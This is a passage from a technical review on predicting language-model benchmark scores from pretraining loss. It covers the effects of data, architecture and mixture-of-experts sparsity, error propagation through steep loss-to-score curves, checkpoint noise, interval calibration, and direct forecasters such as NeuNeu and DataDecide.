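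Changing the data moved the curve substantially, and removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect in bits per byte, and switching between Llama, GPT and Mamba had very little effect. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate, weight decay or schedule (cosine or warmup-stable-decay) made no meaningful difference.

The table shows their six models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The average validation loss is over five collections of text, and the average task loss is over five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

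| Training data | Architecture | Average validation loss | HellaSwag task loss | MMLU task loss | Average task loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

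The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but the C4 model's average task loss is 0.74 higher. Over 80% of that gap comes from MMLU, whose exam questions suit a model trained on educational pages. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag, so no single correction for a change of data would work on every benchmark. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but are well behind FineWeb-Edu on average task loss.

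The architectures match closely on average but differ more on some individual tasks. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but on ARC-Easy, Mamba's task loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. In a slightly smaller pair, Mamba's task loss is lower by 0.36. These gaps are much smaller than the effect of data on MMLU, but large enough that a developer should check before assuming that architecture has no effect on a particular task.

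Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured losses on test sets, which still have to be converted into scores. Their Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, even though the law fitted its task loss well. All nine of their benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of common sense or knowledge, so the results don't cover writing programs or working through long problems.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they lacked the compute to train every combination of data, tokenizer and architecture. When they compared tokenizers, some released Llama models were well off the curve, possibly because those models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. They still think other architectures are unlikely to change the law much, but the three they tested are all dense, meaning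 that they use every parameter for every token.

### Irregular tasks and shared curves

Lourie and colleagues found that benchmark scores on only 18 (39%) of the 46 tasks Gadre and colleagues had tested followed a close linear trend after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The 39% figure depends on a strict definition of regularity. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although a logistic curve can fit it once some models are past the jump. Many of the models were also small, and some tasks may have been too hard for them. The figure is a reason for caution when forecasting an arbitrary task from small models, but it doesn't mean that the other 61% of benchmarks are unpredictable at every scale.

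Regular behaviour in one experiment also failed to carry over to another. Gadre and colleagues' work and DataDecide, the collection of small models that Bu and colleagues used, had ten tasks in common. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of both sets of models on C4 and found different trends on three of the ten:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in DataDecide. The two teams had used different numbers of answer options.
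- On MMLU, both sets of models improved, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

A wider range of models might have revealed the same trend on BoolQ, so that case doesn't show that the relationship changed. The CommonsenseQA case is more serious for anyone reusing a mapping, because a detail of the test may have changed the curve. Lourie and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better measurement methods could make scaling more reliable.

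A year later, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues relied on the principle that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities if they have the same loss. They call this perplexity-capability correspondence. It is compatible with their earlier position, because a benchmark score can follow an unpredictable curve even if every model trained on the same data follows that same curve. A developer could then choose the architecture with the lower loss without knowing what score it will get.

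They checked the principle on transformers that place normalization layers, which control the size of the numbers inside the network, either before or after each block of computation. On several multiple-choice tasks where small models show some skill, both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. They also varied the width, depth and number of attention heads at random and found similar results.

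This is useful support because it concerns accuracy as well as loss. But the models were all dense transformers with at most 268 million parameters, trained on one dataset with one tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues for the claim that equal loss means equal capability, but that claim goes further than the cited paper's measurements of task loss. Lourie and colleagues also accept that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so their method is little help for choosing between datasets.

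### Mixtures of experts at equal loss

Mixtures of experts are the clearest exception among architectures. They differ in sparsity, the share of each layer's experts (small networks) that the model leaves unused for a given token:

sparsity = 1 − (experts used per token / total experts)

A layer that uses 2 of 8 experts has a sparsity of 75%, and one that uses 2 of 128 has a sparsity of 98.4%. Adding experts lets a model store more without doing more computation per token.

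Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple plotted benchmark errors against pretraining loss for models with different levels of sparsity in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). The models followed the same curve on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token for this kind of task. Consistent with this, letting models write out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The researchers call for further analysis and note that the experiments' small scale may have affected the result.

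Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger effect on mathematics. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active per token. Adding experts steadily lowered the training and validation loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as that loss fell, regardless of sparsity. On GSM8K and a harder variant, the task loss fell at first and then rose as experts were added, and accuracy could fall too. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better on these mathematics problems.

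A mapping fitted to models with few experts could therefore predict that the GSM8K score will rise when it actually falls. Marin's move from the Delphi ladder to mixtures of experts calls for a new mapping for mathematics, even if the old one still works for common-sense tasks.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) similarly found that mixtures of experts matched dense models of the same total size on memory tasks but not on reasoning tasks. It compares models of equal size, so it doesn't show how they compare at equal loss.

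Nakamura and colleagues also found that the learning rate and the initial weights could produce a similar gap between memory and reasoning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimization settings made no difference, which seems to conflict with this result, but their benchmarks contained no multi-step mathematics. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, Nakamura and colleagues saw nothing unusual either.

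### Scores plotted against compression

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that a single line fits models from different companies well, which is surprising if data changes the mapping so much. They tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent text, which for English is nearly the same as bits per byte. The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 points.

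Huang and colleagues' choice of text helps to explain this. They measured loss on web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. Training on more mathematics both lowers the loss on mathematics papers and raises the mathematics score, so the loss already reflects much of the data's effect. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. On MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.890 to −0.930.

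Two mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and Jamba, also fitted the line for programming. This is weak evidence against the sparsity effect, because two models are too few to detect a difference of a few points, and the comparison didn't cover reading comprehension or multi-step mathematics.

Models trained on benchmark-like data were outliers. The three Qwen models scored above the fitted line on mathematics, and Huang and colleagues excluded them from that fit because they appeared to have been trained on GSM8K's training questions and on both the training and test questions from MATH. The DeepSeek-Coder models consistently scored above the line on programming, perhaps for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-trained base models and fairly short inputs.

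Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison between compression and coding ability with newer code models and found that the relationship was no longer clearly linear. They then built a broader test that covered several programming languages and included explaining and repairing code. To keep formatting errors from distorting the scores, they briefly trained every model on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers. For one small model, this cut the number of empty answers from 136 to 1.

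With these changes, the logarithm of the average score fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. On this curve, each equal improvement in compression multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gains in points keep growing. A straight line fitted to the raw scores of weaker models would therefore underpredict stronger ones. Xuyang and colleagues found worse fits for single tasks and for the database language SQL, and they say the relationship is not yet accurate enough to calculate scores.

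### Chemical language models

A chemistry study covers a case where the final task is further removed from the training task. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models of up to 204 million parameters to fill in hidden symbols in strings that represent molecules. They then used the models to predict 36 molecular properties, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by training a linear predictor on its internal representations.

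The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, data and compute. Larger models also tended to predict the properties better. Increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens improved predictions, but at 5.3 billion they improved little or got worse. Longer training was the least reliable way to improve them. In a 4.87-million-parameter model trained for four passes through the data, results peaked before the end of the first pass. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the linear predictor tended to get worse as the loss fell.

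The models' loss also fell on the molecules in the tests, so unfamiliar molecules were not the cause. The models kept getting better at filling in symbols, while their representations became less useful for predicting properties. Measures of flatness, which Liu and colleagues had linked to better results in text models, did not reliably identify the best checkpoints either.

These models are much smaller than current language models and learn by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next token, so the result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. But it is evidence against assuming that a lower loss leads to better results in every field that uses language-model methods.

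### When to reuse a mapping

The evidence supports reusing a mapping when the training data, validation text and test format stay the same and the new model's loss falls within the range used to fit the mapping.

| What changes | What to do with the old mapping |
| --- | --- |
| Size or training length of a dense model | Reuse it |
| One dense architecture for another | Reuse it after checking a few checkpoints on each benchmark |
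| Tokenizer | Convert to bits per byte and check; refit if the mapping uses task loss |
| Number of experts, or experts used per token | Check it for knowledge and common sense; refit for mathematics and reading comprehension |
| Mix of training data, including a switch during the run | Refit |
| Validation text | Measure the old models on the new text and refit |
| Answer options or prompt format | Retest the old models and refit |
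| Training objective, or a new kind of task | Start again, without assuming that lower loss helps |

Checking an old mapping against a new model takes little compute compared with training a new ladder. A developer tests several checkpoints of the new model and compares their scores with the old curve. If the scores scatter around the curve about as much as the old models' scores did, the developer can keep the mapping. If they fall consistently on one side, the developer has to refit it. Only checkpoints that score above chance are useful for this check.

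## How small loss errors become large score errors

Even a mapping from loss to score that fits the new model can turn a good loss forecast into a poor score forecast. Where that mapping is steep, a tiny error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by several points.

### The slope of the mapping

Let f be the fitted mapping, L the loss that the run actually reaches, and ΔL the error in the loss forecast. The forecast score is f(L + ΔL), and its error has two parts:

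score error = [f(L + ΔL) − f(L)] + [f(L) − actual score]

The first bracket is the cost of the wrong loss. The second is the mapping's own error, which would remain even if the loss forecast were perfect. For a small ΔL, the first bracket is roughly the slope of the curve times the loss error:

score error ≈ f′(L) × ΔL + mapping error

On a logistic curve, the slope is −k × a × s × (1 − s), where k is the steepness, a is the distance from the score from guessing to the ceiling, and s is the share of that distance the model has covered. The curve is steepest halfway up, where the slope is −ka/4.

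On a test with four options per question, scores run from 25% to 100%, so a is 75 points. If the steepness is 20 per nat, the slope at the midpoint is 20 × 75 / 4 = 375 points per nat. An error of 0.01 nats, which is only 0.5% of a loss of 2 nats, then changes the predicted score by about 3.75 points.

| Steepness per nat | Loss range in which the score climbs from 32.5% to 92.5% | Cost of a 0.01-nat error at either end | Cost at the midpoint (62.5%) |
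| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.88 nats | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 60 | 0.07 nats | 4.1 points | 11.3 points |

Marin's registered loss forecasts were off by 0.2% in one case and up to 1% in another. At a loss of 2 nats and a steepness of 20, those errors would shift the predicted score by 1.5 to 7.5 points at the midpoint.

The steepness of real curves varies a lot between benchmarks. In the model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues, it ranged from 2.2 on CommonsenseQA to 12.7 on HellaSwag. These figures are per bit per byte of task loss, so they aren't comparable with the per-nat figures above. At the midpoint, an error of 0.01 bits per byte would produce a score error of 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on HellaSwag. These slopes are fairly gentle, but task loss is hard to forecast. The ladder's average error in task loss was 5.2% for the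 7-billion-parameter target and 6.6% for the 13-billion-parameter one, many times the error of a good forecast of general loss.

The ladder's ARC-Easy forecast for the smaller target was 76.6%, which was 8 points too low. Given the true task loss, the mapping from loss to score would have predicted about 80.8%, so the 13.3% loss error accounted for 4.2 points of the miss and the mapping's own error for the other 3.8. On CommonsenseQA, a loss error of 11.7% came with a score error of only 3.1 points because the loss-to-score curve is so flat.

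### What a percentage of loss is worth in compute

Errors in loss forecasts look small partly because researchers report them as a percentage of the whole loss, most of which no amount of compute can remove. Microsoft's scaling law for MAI-Base-2, as Bu and colleagues quote it, gives a final loss of 0.804 and a floor of 0.696. More compute could remove at most the 0.108 between them, and doubling the run's compute would remove only 0.0125.

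Inverting the law converts a loss error into a change in compute. The reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.177), so lowering it by a fraction r takes (1 − r)^(−1/0.177) times the compute. An error of 0.3% is 0.0024, or 2.2% of the reducible loss. Lowering the loss by that much takes 0.978^(−5.65), or about 1.14, times the compute.

| Error as a share of total loss | Share of reducible loss | Extra compute needed to lower the loss by this much | Cut in compute that would raise the loss by this much |
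| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 14% | 12% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 55% | 33% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 149% | 54% |

An error of 0.3% in the forecast loss is equivalent to about 14% of the compute used to train MAI-Base-2, or some 18 times the compute of the largest run in Microsoft's ladder. If the forecast is 1% too low, reaching the predicted loss would have taken about 50% more compute.

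The same percentage error in loss corresponds to different amounts of compute under different scaling laws. The floor makes up 92% of the loss for Chinchilla and 87% for MAI-Base-2. For Chinchilla, a 0.3% error corresponds to about 24% of compute under the corrected law. Two teams that both report a 0.3% error may therefore have made forecasts of quite different quality. Dividing the error by the loss drop expected from doubling compute would make the forecasts easier to compare.

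### Tasks with many steps

The success rate on long tasks rises steeply even if each step improves gently, just as it does for answers of several tokens. If the steps are independent, the success rate is again p^n, where n is the number of steps and p is the chance of getting each step right. The table shows how much a change of half a percentage point in p affects the success rate.

| Steps | 97.5% reliable | 98% reliable | 98.5% reliable |
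| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 77.6% | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| 50 | 28.2% | 36.4% | 47.0% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

A forecast of 98% per-step accuracy, plus or minus half a percentage point, implies a success rate of 28% to 47% on a 50-step task. On a 200-step task, the range spans fewer percentage points, but the highest rate is nearly eight times the lowest.

If each step succeeds with probability p, the step loss is −ln p and the success rate over n steps is e^(−n × step loss). An error of ΔL in the step loss therefore multiplies the forecast by e^(−nΔL), so n has the same role as the steepness in the earlier formula. For example, raising the per-step success rate from 98% to 98.5% lowers the step loss by only 0.005 nats, but over 50 steps it multiplies the overall success rate by 1.29.

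The same change lengthens the task that the model completes half the time from 34 steps to 46. Real steps aren't independent. A model that corrects its mistakes does better than the formula predicts, and repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason. The formula is still a fair guide if p is the chance that the model either gets a step right or later corrects its mistake.

### When the position of a threshold is uncertain

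If an ability appears only below some loss threshold, an error in estimating that threshold can change whether the forecast includes the ability. Suppose a developer expects a final loss of 2.00 nats, with a standard error of 0.01, and estimates the threshold from earlier models at 2.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap is 0.02, and its standard error is √(0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.032. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the run has a 74% chance of crossing the threshold.

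Knowing the final loss exactly would raise confidence that the score will rise above chance only to 75%, while reducing the threshold's standard error to 0.01 would raise it to 92%. If the score rises by 375 points for each nat the loss falls below the threshold, the best forecast is 7.5 points above chance, with about a 25% probability that the score stays at chance.

Bhagia and colleagues found a jump of this kind when they asked the models to answer with a letter. Every model in the ladder scored at chance on every benchmark. In the two target models, accuracy jumped on all the benchmarks at once, at around 70,000 training steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 in the 13-billion one. Based on the batch sizes, the jumps came after about 1.2 and 1.3 × 10^22 operations, six to seven times the compute of the ladder's largest run. The ladder's flat scores did not indicate that the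 jump was so close. To forecast scores in this format, the team had to use checkpoints of the target models from after the jump and fit a separate curve for each model.

### Poorly tuned small models

The loss forecast can go wrong before any extrapolation if the small models are poorly tuned. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models needed many tries because few settings worked well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings finished within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

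That margin is wide, at roughly 0.3 nats per token, but four random tries at the smallest size have only a 28% chance of including a setting within it. At 134 million parameters, the chance is 73%. Trying 256 settings at the smallest size uses relatively little compute, since one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much as 65,536 runs of the smallest model.

Bad tuning also biases the loss forecast downward, because it hurts small models most and so makes the curve look steeper than it is. For example, suppose we fix the floor for Microsoft's ladder and draw the power law through only the smallest and largest runs. If the smallest run's loss were 0.02 too high, the forecast for MAI-Base-2 would fall by 0.004, which is 0.5% of the loss and equivalent to about a fifth of the compute. The same error in the largest run would raise the forecast by 0.018, or more than 2%. Careful tuning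 therefore matters most for the largest run in this example, although that run is also the most expensive to tune.

<br>

Even with good tuning, the floor of a fitted scaling law can remain uncertain. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 well-tuned runs, the curves agreed near the data but their floors varied widely, and the floor determines forecasts far beyond the data. This affected their comparison of normalizing before or after each transformer block. Normalizing after each block appeared to win at sizes beyond those they tested when each design had its own floor, but normalizing before each block stayed ahead when the designs shared one.

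*Predict before you train* (2026), which fits a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, reports the same difficulty. Its 136 data points were consistent with any loss floor from 0 to about 0.2, so it gives only an upper limit for the floor. Its extrapolation still uses a floor near zero, although the true floor must be positive, so the forecast tends to underestimate the loss. Repeating the extrapolation with a floor of 0.2 would show how much the forecast depends on this choice.

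### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

A benchmark score also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models trained on Japanese, English and code, saving a checkpoint every few hundred to roughly a thousand steps. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's run, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The standard deviation was 2.5 points for linking names to database entries and 0.5 for mathematics. These standard deviations include any real improvement over that period, so they somewhat overstate the noise.

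On many individual questions, the model kept switching between right and wrong answers until late in training. These swings partly cancelled across tasks, and the overall average had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Larger models were not reliably steadier across the range from 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings in most categories and usually raised scores slightly.

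This noise scatters the loss-score pairs used to fit the mapping. It also makes the target uncertain, because the developer tests one final checkpoint, which could by chance have scored slightly higher or lower.

### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a simple way to judge whether a benchmark is steady enough to forecast:

noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their mean

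signal = (best model's score − worst model's score) / mean score of all the models

Noise is the variation in score between a single run's last checkpoints, and signal is the spread of scores across a group of models trained with similar compute. If 25 models score from 30% to 42%, and a typical model's score varies by 1 point between its last checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12. One suggestion is to use about 20 checkpoints for a good estimate of the noise.

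Checkpoint noise worked as a substitute for the noise between repeated runs, and it takes less compute to measure. The team trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as large ones. Across 30 tasks, noise had a correlation of 0.65 with the error in forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores. Heineman and colleagues argue that noise in the target limits how small an error a forecaster can expect, and that any smaller error is due to luck.

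In practice, forecasts are often far from that limit. In the largest ladder model of Bhagia and colleagues, accuracy across the last ten checkpoints had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge and about 1 point on OpenBookQA. The forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target missed by 10.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.2 on OpenBookQA. Noise of this size can't directly explain such misses, so most of the error comes from the extrapolated curves.

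Heineman and colleagues also tried replacing each benchmark's usual score with its task loss in bits per byte. The ratios below come from 1-billion-parameter models, and the errors come from forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and SQuAD is a reading test.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
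| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Bits per byte gave the lower forecast error on 73% of the benchmarks, with SQuAD a clear exception. But the two error columns are for different quantities. To predict how many MBPP problems the model will solve, a developer still has to convert bits per byte into a pass rate, and that conversion reintroduces the slope and the mapping error. Switching to bits per byte is most useful for choosing between recipes, where the developer needs only a ranking.

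Dropping noisy questions can also help. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test, and its rankings of datasets were 2.6 percentage points more reliable. Some of the noisy subjects contain many mislabelled questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce about seven, since MMLU has 57 subjects, so the link is suggestive at most.

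### Building an interval

An honest forecast gives a range wide enough to cover all these errors. The developer can build one by simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of the ladder's runs, with repeats allowed, and refit both the scaling law and the mapping. Do this many times. The draws must take whole runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are near copies of each other. The 1,400 loss-score pairs in the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues came from only 16 runs.
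2. Vary the choices that the data can't settle, such as the floor and whether the mapping is logistic or exponential.
3. Forecast the largest ladder models from the smaller ones, and widen the spread of simulated losses and scores to match the misses. Misses grow with distance, so the real extrapolation needs a larger allowance than the rehearsal.
4. Put each simulated loss through the mapping fitted to the same sample of runs, so that errors which occur together stay together.
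5. Add the noise between checkpoints and between seeds, then report the range that contains, say, 90% of the simulated scores. Near a threshold, also report the share of simulations that cross it.

The third allowance can be large. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder from 3.2% of the smaller target's compute to 0.1%, the prediction error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

On the curve with a steepness of 20, a standard error of 0.01 nats in the loss forecast becomes 3.75 points of score at the midpoint, 62.5%. If the mapping from loss to score has a standard error of 2 points, the noise is 1 point, and all three errors are independent, the total standard error is about 4.4 points (√(3.75² + 2² + 1²)). A rough 90% interval then runs from 55% to 70%. With a steepness of 60, it runs from about 44% to 81%. Halving the loss error narrows the first interval by only a third, because the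 mapping error and the noise remain. If the loss and mapping errors tend to push the score in the same direction, as they did on the two ARC benchmarks, the interval has to be wider.

### Whether published intervals are calibrated

A forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the result about 90% of the time. Most of the forecasts described so far are single numbers, so their calibration can't be checked. Bhagia and colleagues draw prediction intervals around the curve from task loss to accuracy, but not around the complete forecast, and they don't report how often the intervals contained the result.

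Their published errors allow a rough check of the common practice of judging a forecast by how closely its curve fits the small models. On the ladder, the average fitting error in task loss was between 0.3% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. If the law extrapolates as well as it fits, an interval of three times that error on either side of the forecast should contain nearly every result, but it would have contained only 5 of the 16 task losses measured on the two targets. For the mapping from true task loss to accuracy, the same rule would have contained 8 of 16 results. On ARC-Easy, the law fitted the ladder's task losses to within 1.2% on average but missed those of the targets by 13.3% and 16.0%.

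Sixteen results are too few to establish good calibration, but they are enough to show that these intervals are too narrow. The results also aren't independent, since one unusually good or bad training run shifts many benchmark scores together. A convincing test needs forecasts for many separate runs, which is easier with small models than with frontier ones. NeuNeu's developers did check the calibration of their neural network, which predicts scores directly from checkpoints.

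## Predicting scores directly from checkpoints

Besides average loss, a developer partway through a run can measure each checkpoint's benchmark scores, the probability it assigns to each token of the validation text, and its internal activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers). Several methods use these to predict scores without fitting a curve from loss to score.

### NeuNeu

NeuNeu is a small neural network that continues a run's benchmark history. Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University describe it in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. To forecast one benchmark, it takes three inputs:

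- the scores of the checkpoints tested so far
- the compute gaps between those checkpoints, and from the last one to the point of the forecast
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gave to 256,000 correct tokens of validation text

Suppose a model scored 50% at one checkpoint and 60% one unit of compute later, and the developer wants to predict its score five units after that. The history is then 50%, gap 1, 60%, gap 5. Because the gaps are relative, the same network can make predictions for models of very different sizes.

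The separate probabilities contain information that averaging the loss loses. A checkpoint that gives every correct token a probability of 0.37 has a loss of 1.0, and so does one that gives half of them 0.90 and the other half 0.15, but the two may well have different abilities. NeuNeu compresses the 256,000 probabilities into a short summary, which a six-layer transformer combines with the score history. The network has 19.5 million parameters and runs in seconds on a laptop processor.

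The output is five quantiles of the future score: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The median serves as the forecast, and the outer two form an 80% interval. During training, the penalty for quantile q is

q × (actual − forecast) if the actual score is higher

(1 − q) × (forecast − actual) if it is lower

For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the forecast is one point too low and 0.1 when it is one point too high. Training therefore raises this output until only about a tenth of results lie above it.

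The team trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. With 66 tasks per run, that made 9,504 score histories. They randomly dropped 40% of the checkpoints and merged the gaps around them so that the network would learn to handle irregular histories.

In testing, NeuNeu received the first 20% of a new run and predicted the remaining 80%. The new runs covered different random seeds, a dataset left out of training, Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points. Logistic laws fitted separately to each task had an error of 3.56 points, even though they received the true validation loss at every future checkpoint.

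The comparison also included LC-PFN, an older network that extrapolates learning curves of any kind. Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained versions of it on as many as 10 million artificial curves. The table gives average errors in points. Its second column shows the error from always guessing the task's average score in the training runs.

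| Benchmark | Guessing the average | Logistic law | LC-PFN | NeuNeu, score history only | NeuNeu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

About 90% of NeuNeu's advantage over the logistic laws came from using a flexible network with the run's own score history. The other 10% came from the token probabilities, which nearly halved the error on HellaSwag but barely changed it on MMLU. Replacing these probabilities with their average was no better than using the score history alone.

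This makes the headline comparison uneven. The logistic laws had the true future loss but none of the run's actual scores, while NeuNeu had a fifth of those scores. A logistic curve shifted to pass through those early scores would have been a fairer baseline. The team also didn't compare NeuNeu with the simplest forecast, which repeats the last observed score.

NeuNeu handled unfamiliar models much better than the logistic laws, whose errors on Pythia and the hybrid OLMo model were about four times as large as on new random seeds. Architecture may not be the main reason, because Pythia was also trained on different data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that data matters far more. When the team withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from NeuNeu's training, it still predicted them better than logistic laws fitted to those same tasks.

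NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were well calibrated on average. That figure pools many tasks and runs, so intervals for a single benchmark or an unfamiliar model could be less reliable.

All the tasks were multiple-choice or similar classification tests, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that NeuNeu works on long written answers or on frontier models. It probably also has trouble predicting sudden jumps, like those that *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports in small Pythia models, because a score history that ends before a jump contains little sign of it.

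### Ranking runs and predicting levels

A developer choosing between two runs only needs to know which will finish higher. If the runs will score 60% and 62%, a forecast of 50% and 52% is ten points too low for both but still ranks them correctly. A forecast of 61.5% and 61% is within 1.5 points for both but ranks them in the wrong order.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measures prediction error and decision accuracy separately. Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual scores. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the method correctly picks the higher scorer, and random guessing would get 50%.

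DataDecide measured decision accuracy by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Ranking the datasets by the average benchmark score of the 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. At equal tokens per parameter, training the smaller model takes only about 2% of the larger model's compute.

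Magnusson and colleagues also extrapolated scores with eight versions of the scaling-law approach, and none led to better decisions than ranking datasets at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a scaling law can predict that a dataset which is behind will later overtake another, and a ranking at one size can't. The curves seemed to cross often, though noise makes real crossings hard to identify. Extrapolation apparently added enough error to cancel out whatever it gained from predicting these crossings.

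Checkpoints from unfinished runs led to decisions as good as those from finished smaller models that had used the same compute. The high learning rate in the middle of a run makes a score misleading as an absolute measure, but it probably does less harm when comparing candidates because it affects them all in the same way.

The compute needed to decide which dataset is better depends on the benchmark. Small models ranked datasets well on ARC-Easy with a tiny fraction of the target's compute, but on BoolQ they did little better than guessing. On two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% when the team scored small models by the probability they assigned to correct answers instead of by their pass rate. The same change did not help on mathematics.

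At 1 billion parameters, the scores of repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, which can hide a small difference between datasets. Heineman and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy, but neither signal nor noise did alone.

NeuNeu also ranks runs well. Given the first 20% of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. This result isn't directly comparable with DataDecide's 80%, because NeuNeu's pairs could differ in model size as well as data, and were compared on single tasks instead of an average of ten.

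### Forecasts that use the configuration and code

Training code can reveal the effect of a change later in the run, which early scores can't. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of the training curve from each of 682 public runs, along with the run's settings, description and code excerpts. The language models then predicted the rest of the curve, which usually measured loss and never performance on a separate benchmark.

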